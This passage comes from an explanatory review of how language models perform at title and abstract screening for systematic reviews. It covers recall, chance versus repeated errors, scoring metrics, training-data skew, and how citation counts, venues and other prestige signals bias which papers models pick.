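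Including the review's eligibility criteria in the prompt lowered recall by 4.7 percentage points but raised the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of kept records that are eligible), by 8.1 points. The prompt with the highest recall described the model as "a world-class clinical researcher" and specified the answer format, but gave no screening instructions. Models given this prompt kept 98.8% of the eligible studies but rejected only 8.7% of the ineligible ones. On abstracts, average recall across all prompts was 86.6%, the same as for a single person in the Cochrane Crowd trial, but specificity was 30.9%, compared with 79.2% for people.

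*SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, September 2026) found that, across 22 open-weight models, prompts with explicit inclusion and exclusion criteria scored 28.8% higher on F2 than a generic prompt. F2 gives recall more weight than F1 does, but it can still rise when a model rejects more ineligible records. This result is therefore compatible with the apparently opposite finding above, since criteria can make a model a better classifier overall while causing it to miss some eligible studies.

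People also find some criteria harder to apply than others. In *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening*, five of 11 kinds of exclusion criterion led to no false exclusions, even with a single reviewer. These included simple factual criteria, such as whether a record was a conference abstract or the participants were the wrong age. Waffenschmidt and colleagues similarly note that, of three reviews screened by the same two people, the one with the narrowest question had the best results. The vagueness of the topic probably also explains the recall of about 83% for both people and GPT-5.4 in the gaze review, but Figalová and colleagues did not test this by running the same screeners on a more clearly defined topic.

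### Missing abstracts

Models do worse when they can't see a study's abstract. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata (2026) gave 12 models, the newest from 2025, different parts of the records from two software engineering reviews. Removing the abstract consistently lowered accuracy, while adding the title or keywords to an abstract made no reliable difference. Adam and colleagues found that recall was 6 points lower when models saw only titles than when they saw abstracts.

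Evaluations often leave out records that lack an abstract. Sanghera and colleagues removed 8,604 of them, 6.7% of their data. Hida and colleagues kept only records with a title, an abstract and keywords. This left 126 of 134 in one review and 392 of 448 in the other, though duplicates account for some of the losses. A real review can't discard records without abstracts, and they are unlikely to be a random sample. Older papers and short reports, for example, often have no abstract.

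Including records without abstracts might not change a model's overall recall much. Suppose 6.7% of eligible studies have no abstract, and a model finds 90% of the studies with abstracts but only half of those without. Its overall recall would still be about 87%.

Short or vague abstracts are probably a more common problem than missing ones. They tripled people's error rate, but none of the model evaluations here makes the same comparison.

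### Chance errors and repeated errors

A model may classify the same record differently from one run to the next. Hida and colleagues ran each model five times with temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero, and some models' results still varied. On one review, GPT-4o's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points.

Figalová and colleagues compared individual decisions from their two matching GPT-5.4 runs. Recall was almost identical, at 82.6% and 82.9%, but the decisions differed on 94 records, including 29 eligible studies. A team that ran the model once would have lost about half of those 29 by chance.

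However, chance explains only a minority of the misses. The first run missed 55 eligible studies and the second missed 54, with 40 in common. If the two runs' mistakes had been unrelated, about nine studies would have been missed by both. Something about those 40 studies, or the way the prompt described what to look for, led the model to reject them twice. Repeated errors are a more likely source of bias than chance errors.

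The human screeners' misses overlapped much less. The review lead missed 54 eligible studies and the assistants missed 56, but only six of these were the same. The lead and the first GPT-5.4 run had nine misses in common. These counts are minimums, because a study that all four of the original screeners missed was never confirmed as eligible. Two runs of the same model together found 87% of the eligible studies, while the lead combined with either the assistants or the model found 97% to 98%. On this evidence, a second run of the same model is a poor substitute for a second screener.

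A model can help a reviewer if it catches eligible studies that the reviewer tends to miss. *Detecting false exclusions in single reviewer literature screening*, a study protocol, describes a direct test of this with four tools: ASReview, DistillerSR's AI system, EPPI-Reviewer and Rayyan. The researchers will count how many of the false exclusions in single reviewers' past decisions each tool detects.

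### Scores that hide lost studies

Some common measures make a model that loses most of the evidence look good. *LLM4SCREENLIT* recommends reporting Lost Evidence, the share of eligible studies that screening loses, which is 1 − recall. It also proposes a new score for ranking models, adapted from the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). The MCC is the correlation between a model's decisions and the correct ones:

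MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)].

*TP* is the number of eligible studies that the model keeps and *FN* the number it rejects. *TN* is the number of ineligible records that it rejects and *FP* the number it keeps. A perfect screener scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. The weighted version, WMCC, uses the same formula but first multiplies *TP* and *FN* by a weight, normally 10, so each eligible study counts as much as ten ineligible records.

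The choice of score can change which model looks best. The following results are for four models on a software engineering review with 9,695 articles, 515 of them eligible. The models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

| Model | Accuracy | Lost Evidence | Ineligible records kept | MCC | WMCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.4% | 63.3% | 213 | 0.387 | 0.466 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 43.9% | 331 | 0.481 | 0.604 |
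| GPT-4o | 81.7% | 5.8% | 1,743 | 0.401 | 0.724 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 21.5% | 1.9% | 7,598 | 0.093 | 0.228 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the highest accuracy but loses 326 of the 515 eligible studies. GPT-4.1 mini has the highest MCC and loses 226. GPT-4o has the highest WMCC and loses only 30, but keeps about 1,500 more ineligible records than Claude. GPT-4.1 nano loses even fewer eligible studies, but it rejects so few records that it saves hardly any work, which lowers its WMCC.

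This review is the most striking example in the dataset, but the problem is common. Among the 22 reviews for which *LLM4SCREENLIT* could compare the scores, accuracy and MCC favoured different models in 11, and MCC and WMCC did so in 12. The weight of 10 is a judgement that no independent evidence supports, but in those 12 reviews any weight of 7 or more would have changed the favoured model in the same way.

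A low error rate among rejected records can be misleading in a similar way. Zabaleta and Lin combined several models' votes into a screener that found every eligible record in a test set, then applied it to another 40,981 records, of which it rejected 36,816. They checked a random sample of 500 rejections and found two mistakes, or 0.4%. At that rate, the screener would have rejected about 147 eligible records. The whole project had confirmed only 1,819, so the implied recall is about 93%. Because the sample contained just two mistakes, the recall could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 77% to 99%. The perfect score on the test set is also limited evidence, because the set was drawn from 2,000 records that included only 52 eligible ones.

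### Uneven errors behind a good average

Lost Evidence and WMCC don't account for the kinds of studies lost. GPT-4o lost 30 studies, and its scores would be the same whether those were a random selection, all came from one country, or all reported negative results.

Only three of the 29 evaluations that *LLM4SCREENLIT* examined investigated why models had misclassified records, and those three traced systematic errors to their prompts. None of the model evaluations described above reports recall by study design, country, journal or direction of results among its main findings. Researchers therefore know much more about how many studies models miss than about which ones.

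A model's recall can be high on average but low for one kind of study. Suppose a model keeps 95 of 100 eligible studies, and ten of the 100 have uninformative abstracts. If all five missed studies are among those ten, the model's recall for that group is only 50%.

However, uneven recall doesn't always cause much bias. The human error rates were 6.0% for informative abstracts and 18.4% for uninformative ones. If a fifth of the eligible studies had uninformative abstracts, the formula in the previous section would put the bias in an equally weighted average at only about 2% of the difference in effect between the two groups. If a model made three times as many errors in both groups, the bias would be about 8% of that difference.

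Studies with bad abstracts may well have different results from studies with good ones. A tai chi trial's abstract might mention only balance because the trial found no effect on falls. A screener looking for trials that counted falls would then be more likely to reject it than a trial with a positive result for falls.

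## How could skewed training data affect an inclusion decision?

A language model could reject the trial that reports only balance because the abstract never mentions falls. It could also reject the trial because of what it learned in training about similar trials. Training text covers some topics, languages, sources and findings much more thoroughly than others. This training-data skew could make a model more likely to miss certain kinds of eligible studies.

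Training text affects a screening decision only indirectly, through the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts tokens (words or parts of words), and an algorithm adjusts the weights for each prediction to make the correct token more likely. Text that appears more often causes more adjustments.

When the model screens a record, it processes the criteria and the record with its fixed weights, without looking anything up in its training text. It then assigns a probability to each possible next token, including those that begin "include" and "exclude". Many models write out some reasoning first, and learned assumptions can also affect the decision through that reasoning. Skewed training data can therefore affect the decision only through the weights, for example through how closely they connect "taijiquan" with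 "tai chi".

### What the training text contains

Companies that sell the leading models don't publish their training data, so the available figures come from older models and open projects. According to *MEXA* (2024), English made up more than 92% of the training text for GPT-3 and 89.7% for Llama 2. The science collection in *Common Corpus* (2025), a large open training dataset, is nearly 85% English, and the research papers in an earlier dataset, The Pile, were all in English. Much published research is in English, so these percentages don't show how under-represented other languages are.

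*Olmo 3* (2025) describes in more detail the data used to train an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The main training mix held 5.93 trillion tokens, 76.1% from web pages and 13.6% from academic PDFs. The developers kept only English documents from both sources, and their PDF crawler did not bypass paywalls. They also discarded PDFs that were more than 30% tables or 20% numbers, which could have removed some reports full of results.

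Paywalls hide a large part of the literature from such a crawler. Hook (2026), in *The machine use of human beings*, found that 30% of journal articles published since 1945 are open access, although the share for 2025 is 61%. Subscription articles can still reach a model through open-access papers that describe them. Of the subscription articles, 44% had been cited by at least one open-access article, but another 41% had never been cited. Hook treats one citation as enough to pass on a result, which he acknowledges is optimistic. However, many publishers show abstracts for free, so a model may have been trained on a paper's abstract but not its full text.

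Heavily cited studies appear in the training text many times because citing papers, textbooks and web pages all restate their findings. Removing duplicates doesn't undo this. The Olmo 3 team cut its web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion by removing copies and near-copies, but a thousand differently worded descriptions of one trial would remain. The team also repeated some text on purpose. Its arXiv collection held 21.4 billion tokens and supplied 50.8 billion to the final mix, so the average paper appeared more than twice. The much larger PDF collection supplied fewer tokens than it held. This weighting favours physics, mathematics and computer science, which make up most of arXiv, over medicine or education.

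### Familiarity with a paper or its vocabulary

A model may respond differently to a record if its training text often mentioned the study or used similar words. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) examined how repetition affects what a model remembers. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 to name five papers on each of 20 computer science topics without searching. When the papers existed, the model's references matched the real ones more closely for papers with more citations (a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count). Above about 1,000 citations, the references were almost word-perfect.

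Niimi used citation counts as a proxy for repetition in the training data, which OpenAI does not disclose. The correlation between citations and accurate recall therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that repetition caused the accurate recall. The sample also contained only papers that GPT-4.1 named. Their median citation count was 818, so the experiment provides little evidence about the obscure studies that a systematic review is supposed to find.

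In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) ran a larger test, checking 69,557 references from ten models against three databases. The share with no confirmed match was 26.6% in language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser attributes the differences to training coverage, since structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. Some of the gap may instead reflect how well the databases cover each field.

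A screening model also doesn't need to remember a paper to include it, because it is given the abstract. Whether models favour text they find easy to predict is more relevant. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, cite earlier research in which models gave such text higher scores than people did. In their own experiment, two pretrained models chose the better of two short stories. One was about 2.3 percentage points more likely to pick the more predictable story in an average pair, while the other was slightly less likely to pick it. On this evidence, the effect is small, at least for fiction.

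If familiarity affects screening, a model should miss little-cited, very recent or unusually worded studies more often, even when its input omits journal names and citation counts. Replacing rare words with common synonyms should recover some of these studies.

Data leakage, in which training data overlap with the test material, could also make models look better in evaluations than they would be on a new review. Figalová and colleagues could not check for it because the developers of the models they used do not release training data. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) argues that leakage was unlikely to have affected its benchmark, because newer models did only marginally better than older ones. That argument is weak, since the older models may have been trained on the same papers.

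### Words that signal prestige

Training text often praises famous journals and institutions, so a model may learn to treat signs of prestige as signs of quality. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about invented people, buildings and events, each attributed to an invented source. Eleven models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Because the sources were invented, the models could not have learned their track records and must have responded to the type of source. Repeating the less credible source's claim in the prompt could reverse the preference.

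Models also favor some real journals over others, depending on the subject. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found that models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when its name was on health papers, but 19% of the time on computer vision papers. Where models had strong source preferences, their rankings tended to agree, possibly because developers train on much of the same web text. If so, a second model may share the first one's bias.

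Eligibility criteria rarely mention prestige, so it should not affect screening. If skewed training data has led a model to favour prestigious sources, changing only the name of the journal or institution will change some decisions, mostly in favour of the better-known one.

### Expectations about what studies find

A model may fill gaps in an abstract with details typical of similar studies. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025), a further analysis of the GPT-4.1 references, provides a hint of this. Titles and first authors were more accurate for papers with more citations, but publication years were not. Niimi interprets this as the model usually supplying a year when research on the topic was active, instead of remembering the paper's own date.

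*Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) compared decisions by models and researchers on over 1,000 papers from six software engineering reviews and examined the disagreements. In a review of generative AI in education, one model repeatedly treated papers as being about education when neither the title nor the abstract mentioned it. This made it include ineligible papers, but a wrong assumption can also exclude eligible ones. Mäntylä and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in training text could lead several models to make the same mistake. Their example is the belief that code reviews mainly catch functional defects, when the evidence shows that they mostly catch maintainability problems. They did not trace any particular exclusion to that belief.

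A model's expectations could cause bias even if they are accurate on average. Suppose that most tai chi trials that counted falls mention falls in their abstracts, especially when tai chi reduced them. If an abstract doesn't mention falls, a model that has learned this pattern may infer that the trial did not count them. It would usually be right, but the trials it wrongly excluded would tend to be those that found no benefit. If models do this, false exclusions should be more common among studies with unexpected or null results, particularly when the abstract leaves out relevant information.

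### Terms from other languages and fields

Models may also misunderstand a term if their training text seldom used it in the sense the review intends. In one of the software engineering reviews, on time pressure, one model did not count security audits or user-experience design as software development tasks. In another, on women's participation in open-source projects, models rejected papers about disengagement because the abstracts did not use words such as "participation" or "contribution". Mäntylä and colleagues point out that training text may use terms more broadly or narrowly than a review does.

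The same could happen with translated research. A report of a Chinese tai chi trial might use "taijiquan" or "shadow boxing", and an awkward translation might use "tumbles" for falls. A model trained on little Chinese research may not recognize that these terms mean tai chi and falls. If so, recall should be lower for terms that are rare in English-language research on the topic, and listing the synonyms in the prompt should help. If the model misunderstands a term, rather than merely preferring familiar wording, it should also fail to explain the term correctly when asked.

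### How later training could change these effects

After pretraining, developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers. They then train a preference model to predict people's choices and use its scores to train the language model. This training could strengthen or weaken each mechanism.

People tend to prefer familiar text, so their ratings could teach a model to favour it too. Nik Khah and Bahreini looked for this effect in two families of small models, which they tested after each stage of training. The models' own stories became more predictable, but when the trained models judged pairs of stories, none of them increased its preference for the more predictable story by as much as one percentage point. The data can't rule out an increase of about five points for the most different pairs. Training also made the judges more sensitive to a story's length and to the order in which the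 two stories appeared. If screening models behave similarly, the length of an abstract may affect an inclusion decision more than its familiarity does.

A model's preferences among sources can change a great deal after pretraining. Khan and colleagues found markedly different preferences in two models built from the same Llama base. One was trained on the outputs of a reasoning model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human ratings. Raters might strengthen a prestige bias by rewarding answers that mention famous journals, or weaken it by rewarding attention to methods.

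Niimi notes that this kind of training can penalise "I don't know" and reward confident answers, which encourages a model to fill in missing information. Training that rewards admitting uncertainty should discourage this, and the model could then keep unclear records for full-text reading.

Raters who know other fields and languages could correct a model's misunderstandings of terms, but a narrow group could pass its own usage on to the model. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) found that some of the words ChatGPT overuses were probably not over-represented in its training text, and mentions the hypothesis that human raters caused the overuse. Training can also amplify small quirks in ratings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on features such as length and found that their preferences differed from those of most human raters in 39.4% of evaluations.

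### Why borderline records are most at risk

A simple model shows where a given amount of skew would do the most harm. Let *p* be the probability that a language model includes a record, and suppose that

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = fit to the criteria + familiarity term.

The left side is the log-odds of inclusion, which is 0 when *p* is 50%. The familiarity term is 0 for a familiar kind of study and −1 for an unfamiliar one.

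| Record | Fit to the criteria | Chance of inclusion if familiar | Chance of inclusion if unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly eligible | 4 | 98% | 95% |
| Borderline | 0.5 | 62% | 38% |
| Clearly ineligible | −4 | 2% | 1% |

The same penalty lowers the probability of inclusion by three percentage points for the clear case and by 24 for the borderline case, which is the largest drop a penalty of 1 can cause for any record. If the language model always gives its more probable answer, the clear case is still always included, but the borderline case goes from always included to always excluded.

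If 80% of eligible studies are clear cases and 20% are borderline, recall is 91% for familiar studies and 84% for unfamiliar ones. The borderline studies account for about two thirds of that gap. However, vague abstracts could produce the same gap without any skew in the training data. If 40% of one group's studies were borderline and there were no familiarity penalty, recall for that group would also be 84%. A difference in recall therefore isn't enough to show that training data caused it. If a group's studies were unfamiliar and 40% of them were borderline, its recall would fall to 72%.

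The penalty of 1 is only an illustration. The 2.3-point preference in the story experiment corresponds to a log-odds difference of about 0.1, which would lower the borderline record's chance of inclusion from 62% to 60%.

### How exposure differs between tasks

Training has the most influence when a model names papers from memory, because it can't name a paper it never learned about. In Naser's test, 77% to 92% of the confirmed references were open access, depending on the model, compared with roughly 50% to 55% of the literature. Their median citation counts ranged from 359 to about 1,130, compared with medians of 50 to 100 for the fields.

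A model that ranks a supplied list can consider every paper on it, even those it has never encountered. But the list may include authority metadata, details that indicate a paper's prestige rather than its content. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) gave models each paper's venue, citation count and authors along with its abstract, and found that venue had the strongest influence.

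A model that judges only a title and abstract has the least information, but place names, spelling and trial registration numbers can still hint at a study's origin. In the review of women in open source, the researchers noticed subtle signs in some abstracts that the papers came from doctoral symposia, which the criteria excluded. The models missed these signs, so a clue in the text won't necessarily influence a model.

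A model might also recognise a famous title and recall where the paper appeared. Niimi's results suggest that this would be uncommon, because GPT-4.1 rarely named the right journal for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations. It might remember more if given the full title and abstract instead of just a topic. Even so, the strong skew in papers that models name from memory is a poor guide to the skew to expect in screening.

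### Other reasons for the same missing studies

Gaps in a search can look like training-data skew. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked AI tools to find 102 known articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. Without a library login, Codex, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, found 59% of the articles from 2020 or later but only 28% of those from before 2000, a gap that could easily be mistaken for a learned preference for recent research. With a university login and the same prompt, it found 74% of the newer articles and 72% of the older ones.

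Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, found 15 articles without a login and 79 with one, but even with the login it found only 39% of the pre-2000 articles, compared with 93% of the recent ones. Lack of access therefore explains most of what the tools missed, though perhaps not all of Claude Code's bias towards recent work. Each agent had only one run with a login and one without, so chance may have affected the results.

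Search results also depend on what a database indexes. Web of Science, which covers titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for "Spanish plume", while Google Scholar, which covers full texts, returned 183. Even free articles can be inaccessible to an AI agent. The American Meteorological Society's website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so before login the agent found none of the society's 11 articles. The site allowed Codex's requests, and Codex found eight.

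A model that only screens records avoids these gaps, but it may still receive incomplete records or poorly written criteria. In *SESR-Eval* (2025), a screening dataset from software engineering, 13.6% of the records had no abstract, and some criteria may have been impossible to judge from an abstract.

Mäntylä and colleagues recorded 45 cases in which a model rejected a paper that the researchers kept. They sorted them by cause:

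| Cause | Wrong exclusions |
|---|---|
| Wrong inference about the topic, or a mishandled negative criterion | 14 |
| Disagreement about how broad a term is | 12 |
| Information missing from the abstract | 10 |
| Relevant topic was not the paper's main focus | 5 |
| Criteria combined wrongly | 4 |

In the last four errors, the models required papers to meet all of the inclusion criteria for the review of time pressure, when meeting one was enough. These errors were unrelated to skewed training data. The researchers found them by having a model judge each criterion separately and combining the answers with ordinary code.

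Disagreements about terms are harder to attribute. One model rejected a study at Volvo Trucks because it classified the company as outside the software industry, whereas the researcher counted any company that develops software. The model may have learned a narrow meaning from its training text, or the criterion may have been vague. In either case, defining "software industry" in the prompt might have prevented the mistake.

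## Do models favour well-cited and prestigious papers?

Language models strongly favour well-cited papers when they name references from memory. Signs of prestige can also change which paper a model picks from a supplied list, although the size of that effect is less certain. Nobody seems to have tested whether these signs change decisions to include or exclude a record.

### References from memory

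In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) anonymised the citations in the introductions of 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4 to suggest a reference for each. Over five runs, 64% of its suggestions were real papers. Their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the original references. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for publication year, title length, number of authors and venue. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also favoured highly cited papers.

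Niimi found that models reproduce famous titles more accurately than obscure ones. A garbled reference to an obscure paper may therefore count as invented and drop out of the comparison, because only real papers have citation counts. This alone could produce a gap in citation counts.

In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) checked for this in a larger experiment. They asked GPT-4o for about 275,000 references to accompany 10,000 papers from many fields, and about 43% matched a real publication. For each paper, they compared the matched suggestions with an equal number of the paper's own most-cited references. The matched suggestions still had a higher median citation count.

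About 90% of GPT-4o's real references were among the 10% most cited in their field and year. Over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the human references. GPT-4o's references were also about as close in content to the citing papers as the human references were, so it was not just listing famous papers regardless of topic. Algaba and colleagues describe this preference for highly cited papers as reinforcing the Matthew effect, in which well-known work attracts more attention because it is well known.

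Newer models also favour well-cited papers. In *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, replaced individual citation sentences in 1,746 language-processing papers. For the same type of citation, the papers the models cited had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors cited. The difference was larger where the authors were criticising a paper or contrasting it with their own, which is where people often cite recent, little-known work.

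The ten models in Naser's audit named mostly open-access papers, and the papers they named had far more citations than the median paper in their fields. These comparisons probably overstate the models' preferences, because the prompts asked for the "most important and influential" papers on a topic or the most significant recent advances. A researcher given the same request would also name well-cited papers. Naser gives no source for the field medians, and the open-access share of the literature depends heavily on the years covered, as Hook's figures show. A preference for open-access papers is also hard to separate from a preference for well-cited ones if well-cited papers are more likely to have a free copy online.

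The audit's totals may include more than references that models produced from memory. Some prompts asked models to pick the five most relevant and important papers from a list, and Naser doesn't report citation counts for these separately. Models invented 74.1% of references when asked for recent work and 55.0% when asked for seminal work, but 42% overall, so these figures can't all describe the same set of references.

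Even so, choosing a more accurate model doesn't necessarily bring in a broader range of literature. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano invented the fewest references, but they also had the highest open-access shares and median citation counts.

### Swapping prestige between papers

Well-cited papers may also be better papers, so an experiment on references recalled from memory can't fully separate prestige from content. Jinadu and colleagues tried to separate them with a counterfactual audit, which changes one feature of a record, keeps the rest fixed, and checks whether the model's decision changes.

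They wrote 250 research questions on 25 computer science topics and gave eight models ten candidate papers for each question. Each entry showed the paper's title, abstract, year, venue and citation count, along with its authors' names, institutions and h-indices. (A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) Each model had to recommend one paper per question and briefly justify its choice.

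Each model saw three versions of every list, with the titles, abstracts and order unchanged:

- The original version showed the papers' real metadata.
- In the swapped version, high-authority and low-authority papers traded metadata. For example, a paper on sentiment analysis with 767 citations, from the conference NAACL, traded places with one from a much less prestigious venue that had 60.
- In the boosted version, mid-ranking papers received inflated metadata. One paper's citation count rose from 22 to 110, and its leading author's h-index rose from 4 to 77.

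The researchers also varied the instructions. A neutral prompt asked for the paper that best addressed the question. A mild one told the model not to consider author fame, institutional prestige, h-index or citation counts. A strong one told it to ignore all signs of prestige, including the venue, and to judge only the abstract.

Swapping the metadata changed 39.2% of recommendations, and boosting changed 21.7%. Both figures are averages across all three prompts, including the two with instructions to ignore prestige. With the neutral prompt alone, the swap changed 44.2%.

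| Model | Swapped, neutral prompt | Swapped, mild prompt | Swapped, strong prompt | Swapped, all prompts | Boosted, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 21.2% | 26.0% | 20% | 22.4% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 28.8% | 19% | 24.8% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.6% | 32.0% | 21% | 26.9% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.8% | 32.4% | 22% | 33.2% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 49.0% | 42.5% | 34% | 41.9% | 35.4% |
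| Mistral 7B | 51.6% | 53.6% | 44% | 49.7% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.0% | 54.8% | 40% | 51.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6% | 65.2% | 51% | 63.2% | 35.2% |

The strong-prompt figures are approximate, calculated from the other swapped columns. The top three models are commercial, and Jinadu and colleagues class them as frontier models, the most capable available. The other five are small models with downloadable weights.

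The topic mattered almost as much as the model. The swap changed 15.7% of recommendations on attention mechanisms and 57.8% on text summarisation. Part of this range may be due to how many candidate papers suited each question. Nobody independently judged which paper was the best answer, so some switches may have been between equally good papers.

### How much of the change was chance?

Some recommendations would have changed even if the metadata had stayed the same, because Jinadu and colleagues used each model's default settings, under which its answers can vary. They ran each combination of model, prompt, list and question only once, so they could not measure this variation directly.

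Random variation between runs could explain gpt-5.4's entire change rate under the neutral prompt. If a model picked the same paper 89% of the time and otherwise picked one of the other nine at random, two identical runs would produce different picks about 21% of the time, which matches that rate.

However, chance can't explain all of the changes, because random changes shouldn't consistently raise or lower any group's share of recommendations. The top-ranking papers made up 30% of the candidates. They received 52.1% of recommendations with their real metadata but 32.5% after the swap. The low-ranking papers' share rose from 11.8% to 20.2%. A net 19.6% of recommendations moved away from the top papers, half of the total change.

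The boosted version is another rough check, since chance affects it too. gpt-5.4's change rate was 12.4% in the boosted version and 22.4% in the swapped version. If chance variation was about the same in both, it can't account for much more than 12.4%, which leaves about 10 percentage points for the swap itself. The metadata clearly influenced the models, but 39.2% probably overestimates how often.

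### Did the changes follow prestige?

If models favour prestigious papers, their new choices should usually have higher authority scores. This was true of 68.2% of changes in the boosted version, but only 40.9% in the swapped version. Jinadu and colleagues suggest that the second figure is lower because the swap scrambles the order of prestige and scatters the new choices across the list.

The scoring may better explain the 40.9% figure. A model might first recommend the NAACL paper, then abandon it once it carries the other paper's 60 citations. Almost any new choice will then count as a move towards lower authority if the calculation uses the abandoned paper's original score, but usually as a move towards higher authority if it uses the swapped score. The study doesn't make clear which score it uses. If both papers had their swapped scores, the large shift away from top-ranking papers would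 be hard to reconcile with 40.9%, so the low figure may not be evidence against a preference for prestige.

The 68.2% is also hard to interpret. The researchers tested it against 50%, but random switching might not split evenly between higher and lower scores, because some candidates have inflated scores and the models' first choices were not a random sample. Repeating identical runs and scoring them in the same way would have given a proper baseline.

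Other results suggest that boosting had little effect. Boosted papers received 27.1% of recommendations, compared with 25.6% expected by chance, and both gpt-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked them slightly less often than chance. Mid-ranking papers' share of recommendations rose only from 20.8% to 22.8%. These numbers are also inconsistent with the description of the experiment. If all the boosted papers were mid-ranking, they couldn't have received 27.1% of recommendations when all mid-ranking papers together received 22.8%. The 25.6% chance rate also implies that two or three papers in a typical list were boosted, but the discussion of the results refers to one.

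The fall in the top papers' share after the swap is therefore the audit's best evidence. It doesn't depend on the authority score or the boosted version.

### Which signs of prestige matter?

Jinadu and colleagues estimated the importance of each signal in a pilot with three of the small models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. They repeated the same title and abstract ten times in a list, gave each copy different metadata, and used logistic regression to see which details predicted the model's choice. The resulting weights add up to 1:

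| Signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| Venue | 0.353 |
| Median h-index of the authors | 0.292 |
| Highest h-index among the authors | 0.187 |
| Citation count | 0.137 |
| Institution | 0.031 |

These weights show how important the signals are relative to each other, not how strongly they affect a choice. Together, the five signals predicted the choices poorly, with a McFadden R² of 0.033, where 0 means no improvement over ignoring them. The researchers did not run the pilot on the three commercial models, which may weigh the signals differently.

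Khan and colleagues also found that a paper's venue affects how models judge its quality. They gave 12 models pairs of papers with the same content but different venue labels and asked which was better. When they replaced the venue's name with its h5-index, a citation measure for journals and conferences, models consistently preferred the paper with the higher number. But the models were asked to judge quality, and a venue's reputation is at least weak evidence of quality, while it is no evidence that a study meets a review's eligibility criteria.

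The near-zero weight for institutions conflicts with research on peer review. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) changed details about a paper's authors before asking models to review it. The models consistently favoured authors from highly ranked institutions. *Prestige over merit* (2025), another audit of peer review, cites earlier research on economics papers that also found a preference for elite institutions. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), adding one sentence that attributed a paper to either a "world-leading lab" or a "lesser-known institution" changed the model's ratings, with a disproportionate penalty for the lesser-known institution.

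These results may differ because of how prominently the institution was presented. A sentence about a world-leading lab is hard to miss, whereas the recommendation audit listed institutions alongside h-indices, citation counts and venues for ten papers. The models and tasks also differed. Institutional prestige may well matter when it is the most visible clue, even if it has little added effect in a list that already shows the venue.

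In peer review, as in screening, a model usually judges one paper at a time, though peer review assesses a paper's quality and screening normally doesn't. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that an author's seniority and publication record could affect acceptance decisions on borderline papers. They also found stronger biases in the probabilities that models assigned to possible ratings than in the ratings themselves. A preference can therefore leave most decisions unchanged but still change a close one.

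### Telling a model to ignore prestige

With the strong prompt, 31.4% of recommendations changed after the swap, down from 44.2%. Most of the improvement came from the small models. Gemma 2's rate halved, but the average for the three commercial models fell only from about 25% to 20%. If much of the remaining 20% is chance variation, no instruction about prestige could remove that part.

The mild prompt had little effect overall, with a rate of 41.9%. In the three commercial models, it raised the rate of changes by 2.4 to 4.8 percentage points. None of these increases was statistically significant individually, but the pooled increase of 3.9 points was (p = 0.02). The mild prompt did not mention venue, the strongest signal in the pilot. Telling a model to disregard the other signals may have led it to rely more on venue, although Jinadu and colleagues did not test this. It's also possible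 that the prompt made the models' choices less consistent in general, which repeated runs would have shown.

The instructions changed the models' explanations more than their choices. The share of justifications containing words that the researchers associated with authority fell from 31.6% under the neutral prompt to 13.4% under the mild prompt and 7.6% under the strong one. That is a drop of about three quarters from neutral to strong, while the changes in recommendations fell by less than a third.

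That comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. The strong prompt told the models to base their justifications on the research content, so we would expect them to mention prestige less. About 14% of the mentions were words such as "recent" or "latest", which are not really about prestige. If 15 of the original 44.2 points were chance variation, the strong prompt would have removed about 44% of the rest. Even then, an explanation that doesn't mention prestige would be poor evidence that the choice was unbiased.

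Khan and colleagues found that telling models to disregard sources was mostly ineffective. They also found that the venues a model listed as its preferences often differed from those it favoured when comparing papers, so asking a model about its preferences isn't a reliable way to identify them.

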